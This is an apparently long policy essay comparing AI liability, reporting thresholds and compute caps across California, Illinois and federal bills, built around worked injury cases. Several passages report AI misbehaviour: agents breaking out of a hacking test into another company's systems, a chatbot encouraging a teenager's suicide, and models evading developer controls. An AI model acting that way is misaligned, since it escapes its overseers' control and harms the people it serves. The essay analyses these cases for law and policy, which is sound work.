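*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, also points out that OpenAI said it would "halt further development" if it couldn't operate its technology safely, and that Meta and Anthropic made similar commitments. It claims that none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. That is too strong, given the training pause OpenAI had announced in August. But OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and resume, and a company that fears losing its lead may not pause next time.

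Supporters can also reply that a cap can be worthwhile even if it only slows progress. Suppose the compute used to train the largest models grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold. Together, these are equivalent to a twelvefold increase in compute each year, so a hundredfold increase takes 1.9 years. If a cap stops the growth in compute and methods keep improving at the same rate, the hundredfold increase takes 4.2 years. If the cap pushes developers to improve their methods fourfold a year, it takes 3.3 years. A fixed cap would therefore delay the increase by about one and a half to two and a half years, which would help only if researchers used the time to learn how to make larger models safe.

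## Joining the instruments through safe harbours and preemption

A developer can obey every rule in a threshold law and still release a model that hurts somebody. The legislature has to decide how much that compliance should count in the victim's lawsuit, or leave the courts to decide.

### One injury under four rules

Suppose a criminal uses a model to write a computer worm that ruins a dental clinic's machines, which cost $200,000 to replace. A statute required the developer to test, before release, whether the model would write malware. In one version, the developer skipped the test. In another, it ran the test and the model passed, but nobody followed up an engineer's warning that the model would still write malware if users split the request into small steps.

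Ordinary negligence law treats the skipped test as evidence of carelessness, sometimes conclusive evidence. The clinic must still show that the test would have led to a safeguard that stopped the criminal. If the developer had run the test, that would help its defence, but the clinic could still win by producing the engineer's warning. The type of duty also matters. If the developer's only breach had been publishing a transparency report late, that would hardly help the clinic, because an earlier report wouldn't have stopped the worm.

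A legislature can make compliance a partial defence, usually through a rebuttable presumption. The court would presume that a developer that ran the test was careful unless the clinic produced evidence that it wasn't. A weak presumption changes little, because a negligence plaintiff already has to prove carelessness. A presumption matters more if the clinic needs unusually strong evidence to overcome it, or if it cancels a rule that helps plaintiffs, such as Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule.

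Under an immunity rule, a developer that ran the test would owe the clinic nothing, even if the clinic proved that the developer had carelessly ignored the engineer's warning. Immunity statutes often make an exception for reckless or intentional conduct, so the clinic's lawyers would try to show that managers had understood the danger and released the model anyway.

Preemption can end the claim whether or not the developer complied. If federal law displaces state negligence law on model testing, the clinic can't sue even over the skipped test, unless Congress gives it a federal claim. A regulator might fine the developer, but the clinic would still have to pay for its computers itself.

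| Effect of the safety rule | If the developer skipped the test | If it ran the test but ignored the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Breach is evidence of negligence | The clinic has strong evidence of carelessness | The clinic can win with the engineer's warning |
| Compliance is a partial defence | The clinic has an ordinary negligence claim | The clinic must overcome the presumption |
| Compliance gives immunity | The clinic has an ordinary negligence claim | The clinic loses unless it proves recklessness |
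| Federal law displaces state tort law | The clinic has no state claim | The clinic has no state claim |

The choice also affects precautions that the statute doesn't require. Suppose a developer that has run the test still expects to pay $100 million in damages, and could halve that by spending $20 million on a further precaution. Under ordinary negligence law, the precaution saves $50 million, so it's worth taking. If a presumption makes victims half as likely to win, the precaution saves $25 million and is still worth taking. If it makes them a fifth as likely to win, the precaution saves only $10 million, and the developer will skip it. Under immunity or preemption, the precaution saves nothing in damages.

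None of this depends on whether victims can sue under the safety statute itself. For example, the clinic couldn't sue under Illinois's audit law, SB 315, but that alone wouldn't stop it from suing for negligence.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, combined a compute threshold with a duty of care. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to stop the models from causing or materially enabling critical harms, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

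The state's attorney general would have enforced this duty, with penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million and then $30 million, which is small compared with a $500 million harm. But the attorney general could also have sought compensatory and punitive damages and asked a court to order the developer to stop. Victims would have kept their existing claims but gained no new right to sue.

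Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers. These factors would have been relevant but not conclusive, so a good protocol would have helped the developer without giving it immunity.

Earlier, stricter versions of SB 1047 required "reasonable assurance" that a model wouldn't cause critical harm, exposed developers to perjury charges for false statements to the state, and allowed penalties before any harm occurred. In August 2024, legislators changed the standard to reasonable care, removed the perjury provision, and limited the main penalties to violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had pressed for less enforcement before harm occurs. The amendments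 moved the bill closer to ordinary liability, although the attorney general could still have sought a court order before harm occurred.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) quotes his veto message, in which he asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and number of computations or on its actual risks. He argued that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

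These are mainly objections to the threshold. But a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ figure and imposes no general duty of care. This suggests that SB 1047's duties mattered to him at least as much as how it selected developers.

### Illinois's SB 3444

Illinois considered a very different combination in SB 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced on 4 February 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). The bill would cover models trained with either more than 10²⁶ operations or compute costing more than $100 million.

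Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would not be liable for critical harms if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* describes these harms as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill would also let a developer meet the publication requirements by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's safety rules, or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

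OpenAI supported the bill, and its statement to CBS News stressed transparency, consistent rules across states, and penalties like those in California and New York. Those are reasons to require safety reports, but they don't justify taking away the claims of people a model injures. A better argument for the liability shield is that a developer can't predict or insure against the largest harms, so one jury verdict could bankrupt a company that had followed every published standard.

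Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and said that transparency should come with real accountability. It instead testified in support of SB 3261, which would require independent audits and incident reports.

Anthropic had the better of this argument. SB 53 already makes large developers publish a safety framework and transparency reports, so they would have given up little in return for the shield. The shield would also have applied only to very large harms, which could have given developers a financial incentive to let damage grow. If a developer's carelessness let a worm do $900 million of damage of the kind the bill covers, the developer would owe $900 million if it stopped the worm then, but nothing if the damage reached $1 billion. A liability limit like the one for nuclear plants doesn't have this flaw, because the owner still owes everything up to the limit.

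SB 3444 has not left the state Senate. Its last recorded action was on 22 May, when the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee, according to the Illinois General Assembly. It will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027 unless it passes first. Legislators instead passed SB 315, which requires yearly audits and has no such shield. Zimmermann (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315.

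### Ball's certificates

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that developers do more in return for protection. A government commission would license private organisations to set safety standards. A developer could choose one of them, submit to yearly audits and receive a certificate. While it held the certificate, it would not be liable in tort when other people misused its model, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

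The protection would cover the clinic's case, because a criminal misused the model. It would not cover a model that escapes from its developer's own tests, so OpenAI could still have been sued over the Hugging Face intrusion. It also would not affect liability under statutes, such as consumer protection laws.

Ball compares AI to electricity and telephones, since people defrauded by phone can't sue the phone company. He also imagines a world of apes in which someone discovers a spring whose water gives them human intelligence. He asks whether whoever sells the water should pay for everything the drinkers do afterwards. In his view, liability for misuse would make AI developers pay for the harms of civilisation.

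The phone company comparison fits Ramakrishnan's coding tutor better than it fits the computer worm. A phone company doesn't help write the caller's script, whereas a developer can train its model to refuse requests for malware and watch for suspicious users. Ball himself says frontier developers should monitor for illicit requests.

He also worries that juries would write the rules. They have no special knowledge of AI, their decisions would depend on the facts of whichever cases reach trial, and victims tend to sue the richest company involved. His example is Manus, an agent sold by a Chinese start-up and built partly on Anthropic's models. If it injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however little it was to blame.

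Lawsuits are also expensive. Ball reports that victims receive about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. But the vaccine programme compensates victims, and Ball's proposal includes no fund for doing so. The clinic would get nothing from a certified developer that was merely careless.

Ball would accept weaker protection. It might apply only to incidents that do less than $500 million of damage, with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, or no protection, above that amount. This is nearly the reverse of SB 3444, and it makes more sense because the developer would remain liable for the harms that matter most. Alternatively, certification could create a presumption in every case, although he expects that some developers would then not bother to join.

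### What became of SB 813

California's SB 813 began as a more generous version of this idea. Its sponsor was Fathom, which hoped to become a certifier and where Ball was a fellow. The March 2025 version made certification a complete defence to claims for personal injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. It protected deployers and users as well as developers.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave an example of the consequences. A company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One car kills a pedestrian, and the family can't recover damages from the company or the developer. The committee added that deployers would have a reason not to look for dangers, since knowing about them could make their misconduct look intentional.

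Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. A plaintiff could have overcome the presumption with contrary evidence that the judge accepted, so it would have made little difference in an ordinary negligence case. By June 2026, the bill instead proposed a state commission that would write safety standards for auditors. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed amendments of 24 August that removed the commission and its power to write standards.

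Newsom signed the pared-down SB 813 on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, beneath a summary that still describes the abandoned commission. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems, though no company has to hire one.

The enacted law contains neither immunity nor a presumption. If a plaintiff sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Failing to meet such a standard doesn't by itself make anyone liable.

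If the clinic sued in California, the developer could tell the jury about its audit, and the clinic could respond with the engineer's warning. The result would probably have been the same without SB 813. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, had opposed the original bill partly because companies could already cite compliance with good standards to argue that they had been careful. The clause also has no effect until the agency identifies standards.

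### Will certifiers compete to be lenient?

A developer that pays for its own certificate will be tempted to choose a lenient certifier, and certifiers that want its business may lower their standards. The Judiciary Committee raised this objection to the 2025 bill, whose worst penalty for a bad certifier was the loss of its designation.

Ball relies on that penalty, but extends it to the certifier's customers. If the commission revokes a certifier's licence, every developer it certified loses its protection. A careful developer would then avoid a lax certifier, because a rival's accident could leave both developers without protection.

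The threat works only if revocation is likely enough. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $20 million a year, and losing protection would cost the developer $200 million. The developer will prefer the lenient certifier unless the chance of revocation is more than 10% a year. Serious accidents may be much rarer than that, so the commission would have to catch bad certifiers through its own inspections. If one certifier covered most of the leading developers, the commission might also hesitate to expose them all to liability at once.

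Timing is another problem, because the safe harbour in the 2025 bill depended on whether the model had a certificate when the plaintiff was injured. Revoking the certifier's designation afterwards would have protected later victims but not the people whose injuries revealed the problem. A drafter could let courts disregard negligently issued certificates, or make the certifier share liability for the harm.

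As further safeguards, Ball suggests requiring certifiers' employees to sell their shares in AI companies and keeping people who recently worked in the industry off certifiers' boards. The enacted SB 813 lets verification organisations charge market rates but forbids payments that depend on the result. The ban covers explicit bribes, but a developer that dislikes an honest report can still hire a different organisation the next year.

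Pooled funding would help more, because the developer would no longer pay its own examiner. Anthropic suggested this among other options in its June 2026 policy framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). A public body could also assign the examiner, which would stop developers from seeking out a lenient one.

A lenient audit does less damage under the enacted SB 813 than it would have under the original version, because a jury can hear that the auditor asked easy questions. But the enacted law gives developers little legal reason to volunteer for audits. Some may volunteer anyway because it costs them little extra, since Illinois will require audits of the largest developers from 2028 and the California agency must try to let companies reuse similar audits.

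### When federal law displaces state claims

Congress could override SB 53, SB 813 and SB 315, and perhaps state negligence law as well. Whether negligence claims survived would depend heavily on the federal statute's wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst during a heart procedure, and the patient sued its manufacturer. Federal law barred states from adding their own "requirements" for such devices. The Supreme Court held that the duties in negligence and strict liability law were requirements, so the patient lost those claims. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the federal statute displaced any state "law or regulation" on boat safety. The Court held that this phrase did not cover common-law claims, so a man could sue over a propeller that had killed his wife.

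A clause preserving common-law claims doesn't always protect them from preemption. The federal car-safety statute had one, but in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court still rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints, and the claim would have interfered with that choice. An AI developer might similarly argue that a federal agency had deliberately let it choose its own safeguards.

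The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026, would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside verification. It grew out of a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft would preempt state laws on how developers build models but keep state rules on how people use AI, along with general statutes on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. The preemption would end after three years unless Congress renewed it.

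Negligence is mostly judge-made common law, so it doesn't clearly belong on that list of surviving statutes. The clinic's claim over the skipped test concerns what the developer did before release, so a court might consider it preempted. A claim that the developer failed to notice the criminal's requests after release would be more likely to survive. Trahan has since proposed the CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue, so she presumably doesn't want to abolish their claims, but the FRONTIER Act should explicitly preserve them.

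Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the bill would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe and would override state AI laws. Calling the design requirement a "duty of care" would not settle who could sue over a breach, because the term covers both the duty in negligence law, which exists mainly so that injured people can sue, and the one in SB 1047, which only the state would have been able to enforce.

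Anthropic has written its own federal bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had evaded its developer's controls. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

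The bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That description does not include negligence law. If negligence law survives, the clinic could probably still sue, and it might use a breach of the federal testing rules, instead of the state ones, as evidence.

| Federal text | Could injured people still sue? | Latest reported status |
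|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Uncertain for careless development, more likely for harm tied to later use | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September 2026, with a hearing hoped for in November |
| Senate draft | Depends on who can enforce the duty of care and which state laws it overrides | Under negotiation in mid-September, with no published text |
| Anthropic's draft | Probably, if it displaces only the kinds of state law reported | An early, private draft on 5 November |

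Any of these proposals that hasn't become law by January will have to start again in the next Congress. By contrast, the AI LEAD Act and Senator Blackburn's draft would give injured people a federal claim, showing that Congress can set a national rule without leaving victims dependent on a regulator.

A drafter who wants uniform federal testing rules but also wants to preserve lawsuits could write that the statute replaces state testing and reporting requirements, but not injury claims under state common law. The drafter should add that a developer's compliance is evidence of reasonable care but doesn't bar a claim, and that Congress intends the federal rules to be a minimum. Stating that the rules are a minimum would make it harder for a developer to argue, as Honda did, that a lawsuit interferes with a choice the government meant to leave open.

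## Comparing the instruments on the same cases

The differences between the instruments are easiest to see after something has gone wrong. The three cases below involve a developer subject to ordinary negligence law, a reporting threshold like the one in California's SB 53, and a compute cap. We set both the threshold and the cap at 10²⁶ FLOP to keep the comparison fair.

### A chatbot and a user's death

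Suppose a teenager confides in a chatbot for months, and it encourages him to take his own life. Liability has a good chance of working here. The developer can afford any likely award, and parents who find the conversations on his phone know whom to sue. A developer that expected such suits would have a reason to test long conversations before release and to check users' ages.

The developer probably knew of the danger first, from its tests and conversation records. The lawsuit may make that knowledge public. One complaint that Ramakrishnan cites alleges that Microsoft approved the release of OpenAI's GPT-4o through a joint safety board, knowing that OpenAI had cut its testing short. The allegation is unproven, and the case may settle before a jury examines it.

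SB 53 would probably have changed little. Its risk assessments concern catastrophes, so a developer could complete them without examining how its chatbot responds to a suicidal child. California addressed that danger in SB 243, whose duties depend on whether the product is a companion chatbot, not on model size. A compute cap wouldn't have helped either, because a model trained with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP can encourage despair.

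### Agents that escape a test

Suppose a developer's agents break out of a hacking test and enter another company's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. They damage nothing, but the victim spends $5 million investigating the intrusion and securing its systems. If the developer thought there was a 10% chance of this, the threat of liability would justify spending at most $500,000 on better isolation.

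The developer might not owe even the $5 million. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee sent mass emails to Intel's staff, and the California Supreme Court rejected Intel's tort claim because he hadn't damaged its computers or stopped them from working. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that keeps entering a database without harming it, and thinks a court could compensate the owner only by creating a new duty modelled on computer-crime law. He finds some support for such duties in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), where New York's highest court let victims of a banker's fraud sue his employer for their financial losses because the bank knew or should have known that he might commit fraud. A developer that had seen its agents escape before would be in a similar position.

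SB 53 would have done more before the test, because it requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The developer would have had to consider an escape before running the test. But the statute might not require a report afterwards, because its definition of an incident excludes most break-ins in which nobody is injured. The reporting deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer that doesn't monitor its agents may never discover it. A drafter could fix the discovery problem by requiring developers to monitor dangerous tests and keep the logs.

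The cap would have prevented the intrusion only if the agents needed a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Otherwise the developer could have run the same careless test with a model under the cap. A limit on running speed wouldn't have helped much. 1,200 agents, each using a dense model with 1 trillion parameters to write 50 tokens per second, would need about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, roughly a thousandth of the limit Anthony Aguirre proposes.

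### An openly released model and a mass-casualty attack

In the last case, a developer publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Terrorists remove its safeguards and use it to make a pathogen that kills 10,000 people. At $10 million per death, the harm is $100 billion, but the developer has only $20 billion.

Suppose the chance of such an attack was 1%, and investigators had a 25% chance of tracing it to this model. Society's expected loss was $1 billion, while the developer's was

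0.01 × 0.25 × $20 billion = $50 million

Liability alone would therefore not have persuaded the developer to give up $100 million in profit by keeping the weights private.

If investigators did identify the model, the victims might have a strong case. Ball argues that any liability rule would be close to strict liability for open models, because a developer can always protect a model better by keeping it on its own servers. He considers this a defect, but people who worry about irreversible releases might welcome it. A court could still decide that the benefits of publishing the weights made the risk reasonable.

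Under SB 53, a large developer would have had to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment when it released the model. Outside scientists might have spotted a weak assessment and objected, but the statute doesn't let the state block a release. The state could fine the developer up to $1 million per violation, but only for breaching its duties under the statute.

A cap would have stopped the developer from training this model, and nobody would have needed to prove it was dangerous. Of the three cases, this one favors a cap most. But a cap wouldn't have prevented the attack if an older model below 10²⁶ FLOP could have helped the terrorists just as much, and it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

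| Case | Instrument | What the developer does differently beforehand | Who knows of the danger | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's death | Liability | Tests long conversations and checks ages | The developer, then the family | A lawsuit, and often a settlement |
| | Reporting threshold | Little, since the assessments concern catastrophes | The developer | Probably nothing |
| | Cap | Nothing, if the model is below the cap | The developer | Nothing |
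| Escaped agents | Liability | Spends a little more on isolation | The victim sees the attack but may not know whose agents they are | An uncertain claim for the cost of investigating |
| | Reporting threshold | Assesses the risk of escape | The developer, if it monitors, and the state, if the incident is reportable | A report in some cases, and a small fine for a breach |
| | Cap | Uses a smaller model, perhaps just as carelessly | The same people as under liability | Nothing, unless the model exceeded the cap |
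| Attack with an open model | Liability | Too little, since it can't pay for the harm and may escape blame | The developer, if it tested the model without safeguards | Bankruptcy at worst, and little for most victims |
| | Reporting threshold | Assesses the risk and publishes a summary | The developer and readers of the summary | A small fine for a breach |
| | Cap | Doesn't train the model | Nobody needs to | No attack, unless a smaller model is enough |

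### Centrepiece or supplement

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung want tort law to support regulation, while Gabriel Weil wants liability to be the main tool. Weil contrasts AI with climate change, where a carbon tax makes sense because we can estimate the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide, even though we can't trace a particular flood to a particular power station. He thinks AI is roughly the opposite. It is hard to estimate in advance how much risk a developer's decision adds, so a tax wouldn't match the risk well, but people can more often trace an injury to the system that caused it.

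This is true of the chatbot, whose conversations survive, and of escaped agents that leave logs. It is much less true of the open model, because investigators may never learn what the terrorists used.

Weil also argues that companies know more about their models than regulators do. He expects developers who have to pay for harm to follow the safety rules that are clearly worth their cost, even if no regulator requires it. A regulator would have to guess about the other rules, and would make some too strict and others too lax. He concludes that, for the same reduction in risk, regulation would inhibit innovation at least as much as liability would.

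His argument works best for a developer that can pay and judges its own model's risks realistically. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry about something like the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates an object's value wins the auction and overpays. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models. Four expect to owe $2 billion if they release, so they hold back, but the fifth wrongly expects to owe $100 million and releases its model. Under liability alone, the developer that most underestimates the harm determines the risk the public faces. A rule requiring all five to run the same tests would apply regardless of what each believes.

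Weil also argues that a court has already seen how the system failed. This hindsight should make the award more accurate. But the developer has to choose its precautions beforehand, so a more accurate award improves that choice only if the developer can roughly predict it. In the open-model case, the court also learns how the system failed only after 10,000 people have died.

Ramakrishnan has become more sceptical of liability. In September 2024, he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the law should build on torts because detailed regulation might be premature while highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged. He now thinks they are emerging, and that liability and penalties can't remain the main strategy. Drawing on the history of cyber insurance, Schwarcz and Wolff also doubt that liability is the most effective way to make AI safe (*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, 2025).

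### Whether fear of lawsuits hides risks

Liability may discourage developers from learning how dangerous their models are. A company that investigates a danger can tell a jury that it was diligent. But Ramakrishnan points out that its records may also help plaintiffs prove that the model caused their injuries and that the company knew of the danger, which could lead to punitive damages. Makers of toxic substances face the same problem.

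Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot will do $100 million of harm to users in long conversations. If the developer doesn't study the problem, victims have a 30% chance of winning in court, so the developer expects to pay $30 million. A study would reveal the danger and let the developer prevent some of the harm, but documents from the study would raise the victims' chance of winning to 80%.

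If the developer can prevent 80% of the harm, it will expect to pay only $16 million, so it will do the study. If it can prevent only 40%, it will expect to pay 80% of the remaining $60 million, or $48 million. Preventing $40 million of harm would leave it $18 million worse off. Ramakrishnan's argument is therefore strongest for dangers that developers don't yet know how to fix, which are common at the frontier.

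Companies have commercial reasons to avoid bad news even without lawsuits. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI because regulators push the makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods to test for hazards and disclose them, while AI developers face no comparable regime. SB 53 and the EU AI Act now fill part of that gap. He also stresses that frontier developers employ most of the experts and hold most of the information, so perhaps nobody else can find a danger they don't look for.

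Strict liability would only partly solve this. Plaintiffs would no longer need to prove carelessness, but evidence of it could still lead to punitive damages or a larger award for pain and suffering. Evidence that the model caused the harm would also become more damaging to the developer, since the victim would have little else to prove. For example, a developer might be tempted to publish its weights because misuse would then be harder to trace. Under negligence, it would have to worry that a jury might find the release itself careless. Ramakrishnan notes that strict liability removes this deterrent.

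He suggests extra damages and personal liability for failing to disclose incidents or hire independent evaluators. He also suggests that, after certain catastrophes, a company and its directors and officers could face extra liability if the company had omitted a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might well have prevented the harm.

Ramakrishnan doubts that these would be enough, because any exposure to liability gives developers some reason to avoid creating evidence, and because the worst harms would bankrupt them anyway. All of these penalties also require somebody to hold the developer responsible first, so they are weakest when victims most need the missing evidence to win. In the example where the developer can prevent 40% of the harm, extra damages of $60 million would be enough to make the study worthwhile, since a 30% chance of paying $160 million has an expected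 cost of $48 million. But if victims had only a 3% chance of winning without the study, the extra damages would have to be $1.5 billion.

Van der Merwe and colleagues propose changing the rules earlier. A legislature could require developers to investigate and document their risks, treat doing so as evidence of care, or impose strict liability for some risks. The requirement to investigate would help most, but it is a regulation rather than a liability rule.

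Supporters of liability can best reply that lawsuits also uncover information. Plaintiffs' lawyers can demand internal documents and question employees under oath, and they have a financial reason to keep looking. Ramakrishnan himself cites research that private lawyers have helped start car recalls by investigating defects. He also quotes a claim that the harm lawsuits do to a company's reputation may deter it more than the damages. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) uses case studies from nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity to argue that transparency reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. However, nuclear plants and airlines disclose so much partly because regulators require it, so these examples don't show that AI developers would disclose as much voluntarily.

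Lawsuits are good at uncovering existing documents, but they can't produce the results of a test that nobody ran. This is a strong reason to add a duty to test and report, but not to abolish liability, because a developer that had to run the tests would have much less to gain from ignorance.

A law that requires a company to report only the dangers it finds gives the company another reason not to look for them. The law should therefore specify what the company must investigate and let somebody independent check. Ramakrishnan wants private firms or officials to have the legal power to make these checks before harm occurs. The yearly audits in Illinois are a step in that direction.

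### Speed, reach and capture

The Raine family sued OpenAI in August 2025, and their case was still in pretrial proceedings in December 2026. California's governor signed SB 53 a month after they sued, and it took effect three months later. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that final judgments can take years or decades, and that settlements leave courts few chances to develop the law. But courts can apply the general duty of care to a new kind of accident without waiting for a statute, whereas a compute threshold goes out of date as training methods improve. Weil proposes that legislatures set liability rules early, so that companies know what they might owe before the first judgments.

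In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil responds to Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas who thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law because the norms for AI are still forming. Frazier's worry is fair for negligence, since juries look to industry practice to decide what care is reasonable, but it matters less under strict liability.

Neither side thinks tort law can do much about election interference. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that regulation could require precautions against it. SB 53 doesn't require them, so a reporting threshold covers political harm only if the legislature adds it to the list of duties. A compute cap is a poor tool for this, since small models can write false news stories.

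Weil describes another scenario, in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI then rushes out a dangerous system. No court would make Meta pay for the resulting harm, and Weil accepts that this may justify regulating open releases directly. A compute cap on every developer would limit the race itself, although companies could still race to improve their methods.

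Foreign developers are a problem for all three instruments. A court or regulator can usually collect from a foreign company that has customers and assets in the country, but not from one that only puts weights online. Weil suggests a treaty under which the United States, China and other countries would enforce each other's tort judgments, but admits it may not be feasible. He concedes that a developer might be unable to keep out hackers backed by a foreign government, so he would accept security rules and government help for frontier models. A cap needs either the foreign government's agreement or control over that country's supply of chips.

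Companies may find it harder to capture the courts than a single agency. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many judges in many states decide tort cases, but add that industries have often persuaded legislatures to limit liability. OpenAI, for example, recently supported the liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444.

Ball worries about doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies as well as AI companies. These groups could lobby a central regulator to slow products that compete with them, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's answers. They would have little to lobby for under a reporting law, but much more under a cap with exceptions, because officials would decide which large models anyone could build.

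The cost of a mistake also differs:

- If liability is too harsh, developers withdraw useful services, such as medical advice. If it is too weak, victims bear the losses and developers take too little care.
- If a reporting threshold is too low, small developers do unnecessary paperwork. If it is too high, regulators miss dangerous models.
- If a cap is too low, society loses a whole generation of useful models. If it is too high, it may fail to prevent a catastrophe that nobody can undo.

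Ball thinks one bad court ruling could set American developers back by more than a month, which he considers serious in a race with China. A delay that long seems acceptable if the ruling prevents a disaster, but a bad ruling wouldn't prevent one. Excessive reporting duties would probably do less harm than a bad ruling and be easier to reverse.

### Using the instruments together

Much of this disagreement is about emphasis, because a legislature can use both instruments. For example, it can use a compute threshold to decide who bears strict liability.

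The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers model legislation that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It describes that harm as too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to absorb. But if no insurer could absorb it, the developer probably couldn't pay for it either, so strict liability would deter the developer too little. The bill would work better if it also required testing before release.

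Reports can also help plaintiffs. Suppose a developer's published framework promises to isolate its agents from the internet during hacking tests, and the agents escape because an engineer left a connection open. The victim could use the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. Without the framework, the victim might need an expert to explain what a careful developer would have done. A court could also learn from published frameworks which precautions other companies use, which it would need to know before applying Ramakrishnan's penalty for omitting them.

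The disadvantage is that developers would have another reason to keep their frameworks vague, unless the legislature specified what a framework must contain.

Liability can strengthen a reporting law. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, observe that SB 53 caps its financial penalties at $1 million, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 focused on liability. A developer that saved $10 million by skipping a promised test might risk the fine, but it would be more careful if the omission could also help victims win $50 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this extra threat is especially useful where regulators have trouble detecting violations.

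### What remains in dispute

Combining the instruments doesn't settle how much to rely on each. People who think the worst likely accident would cost a few billion dollars can reasonably put liability first, because large developers and their insurers could cover the damage. People who expect engineered pandemics or a loss of human control have much more reason to want rules that apply before release, or a cap. Weil takes catastrophic risks as seriously as his opponents do, but he thinks punitive damages for near misses can make developers pay for those risks in advance.

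They also disagree about how competent regulators would be. Ball notes that Congress hasn't properly funded the agency that enforces American export controls on AI chips, even though both parties support the controls. This is a bad sign for a compute cap, which would need far more inspection. He also acknowledges that, by most accounts, the British and American AI safety institutes had hired capable experts. A government might therefore be able to judge a developer's safety tests long before it could track every large cluster of chips.

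The last disagreement is about warning incidents. Weil sees no strong reason to think they will be rare, and the break-in at Hugging Face gives his view some support, because it revealed dangerous behaviour without killing anybody. But his scheme also needs courts to award damages for the risk such incidents reveal, and by early December 2026 no court had made OpenAI pay any.
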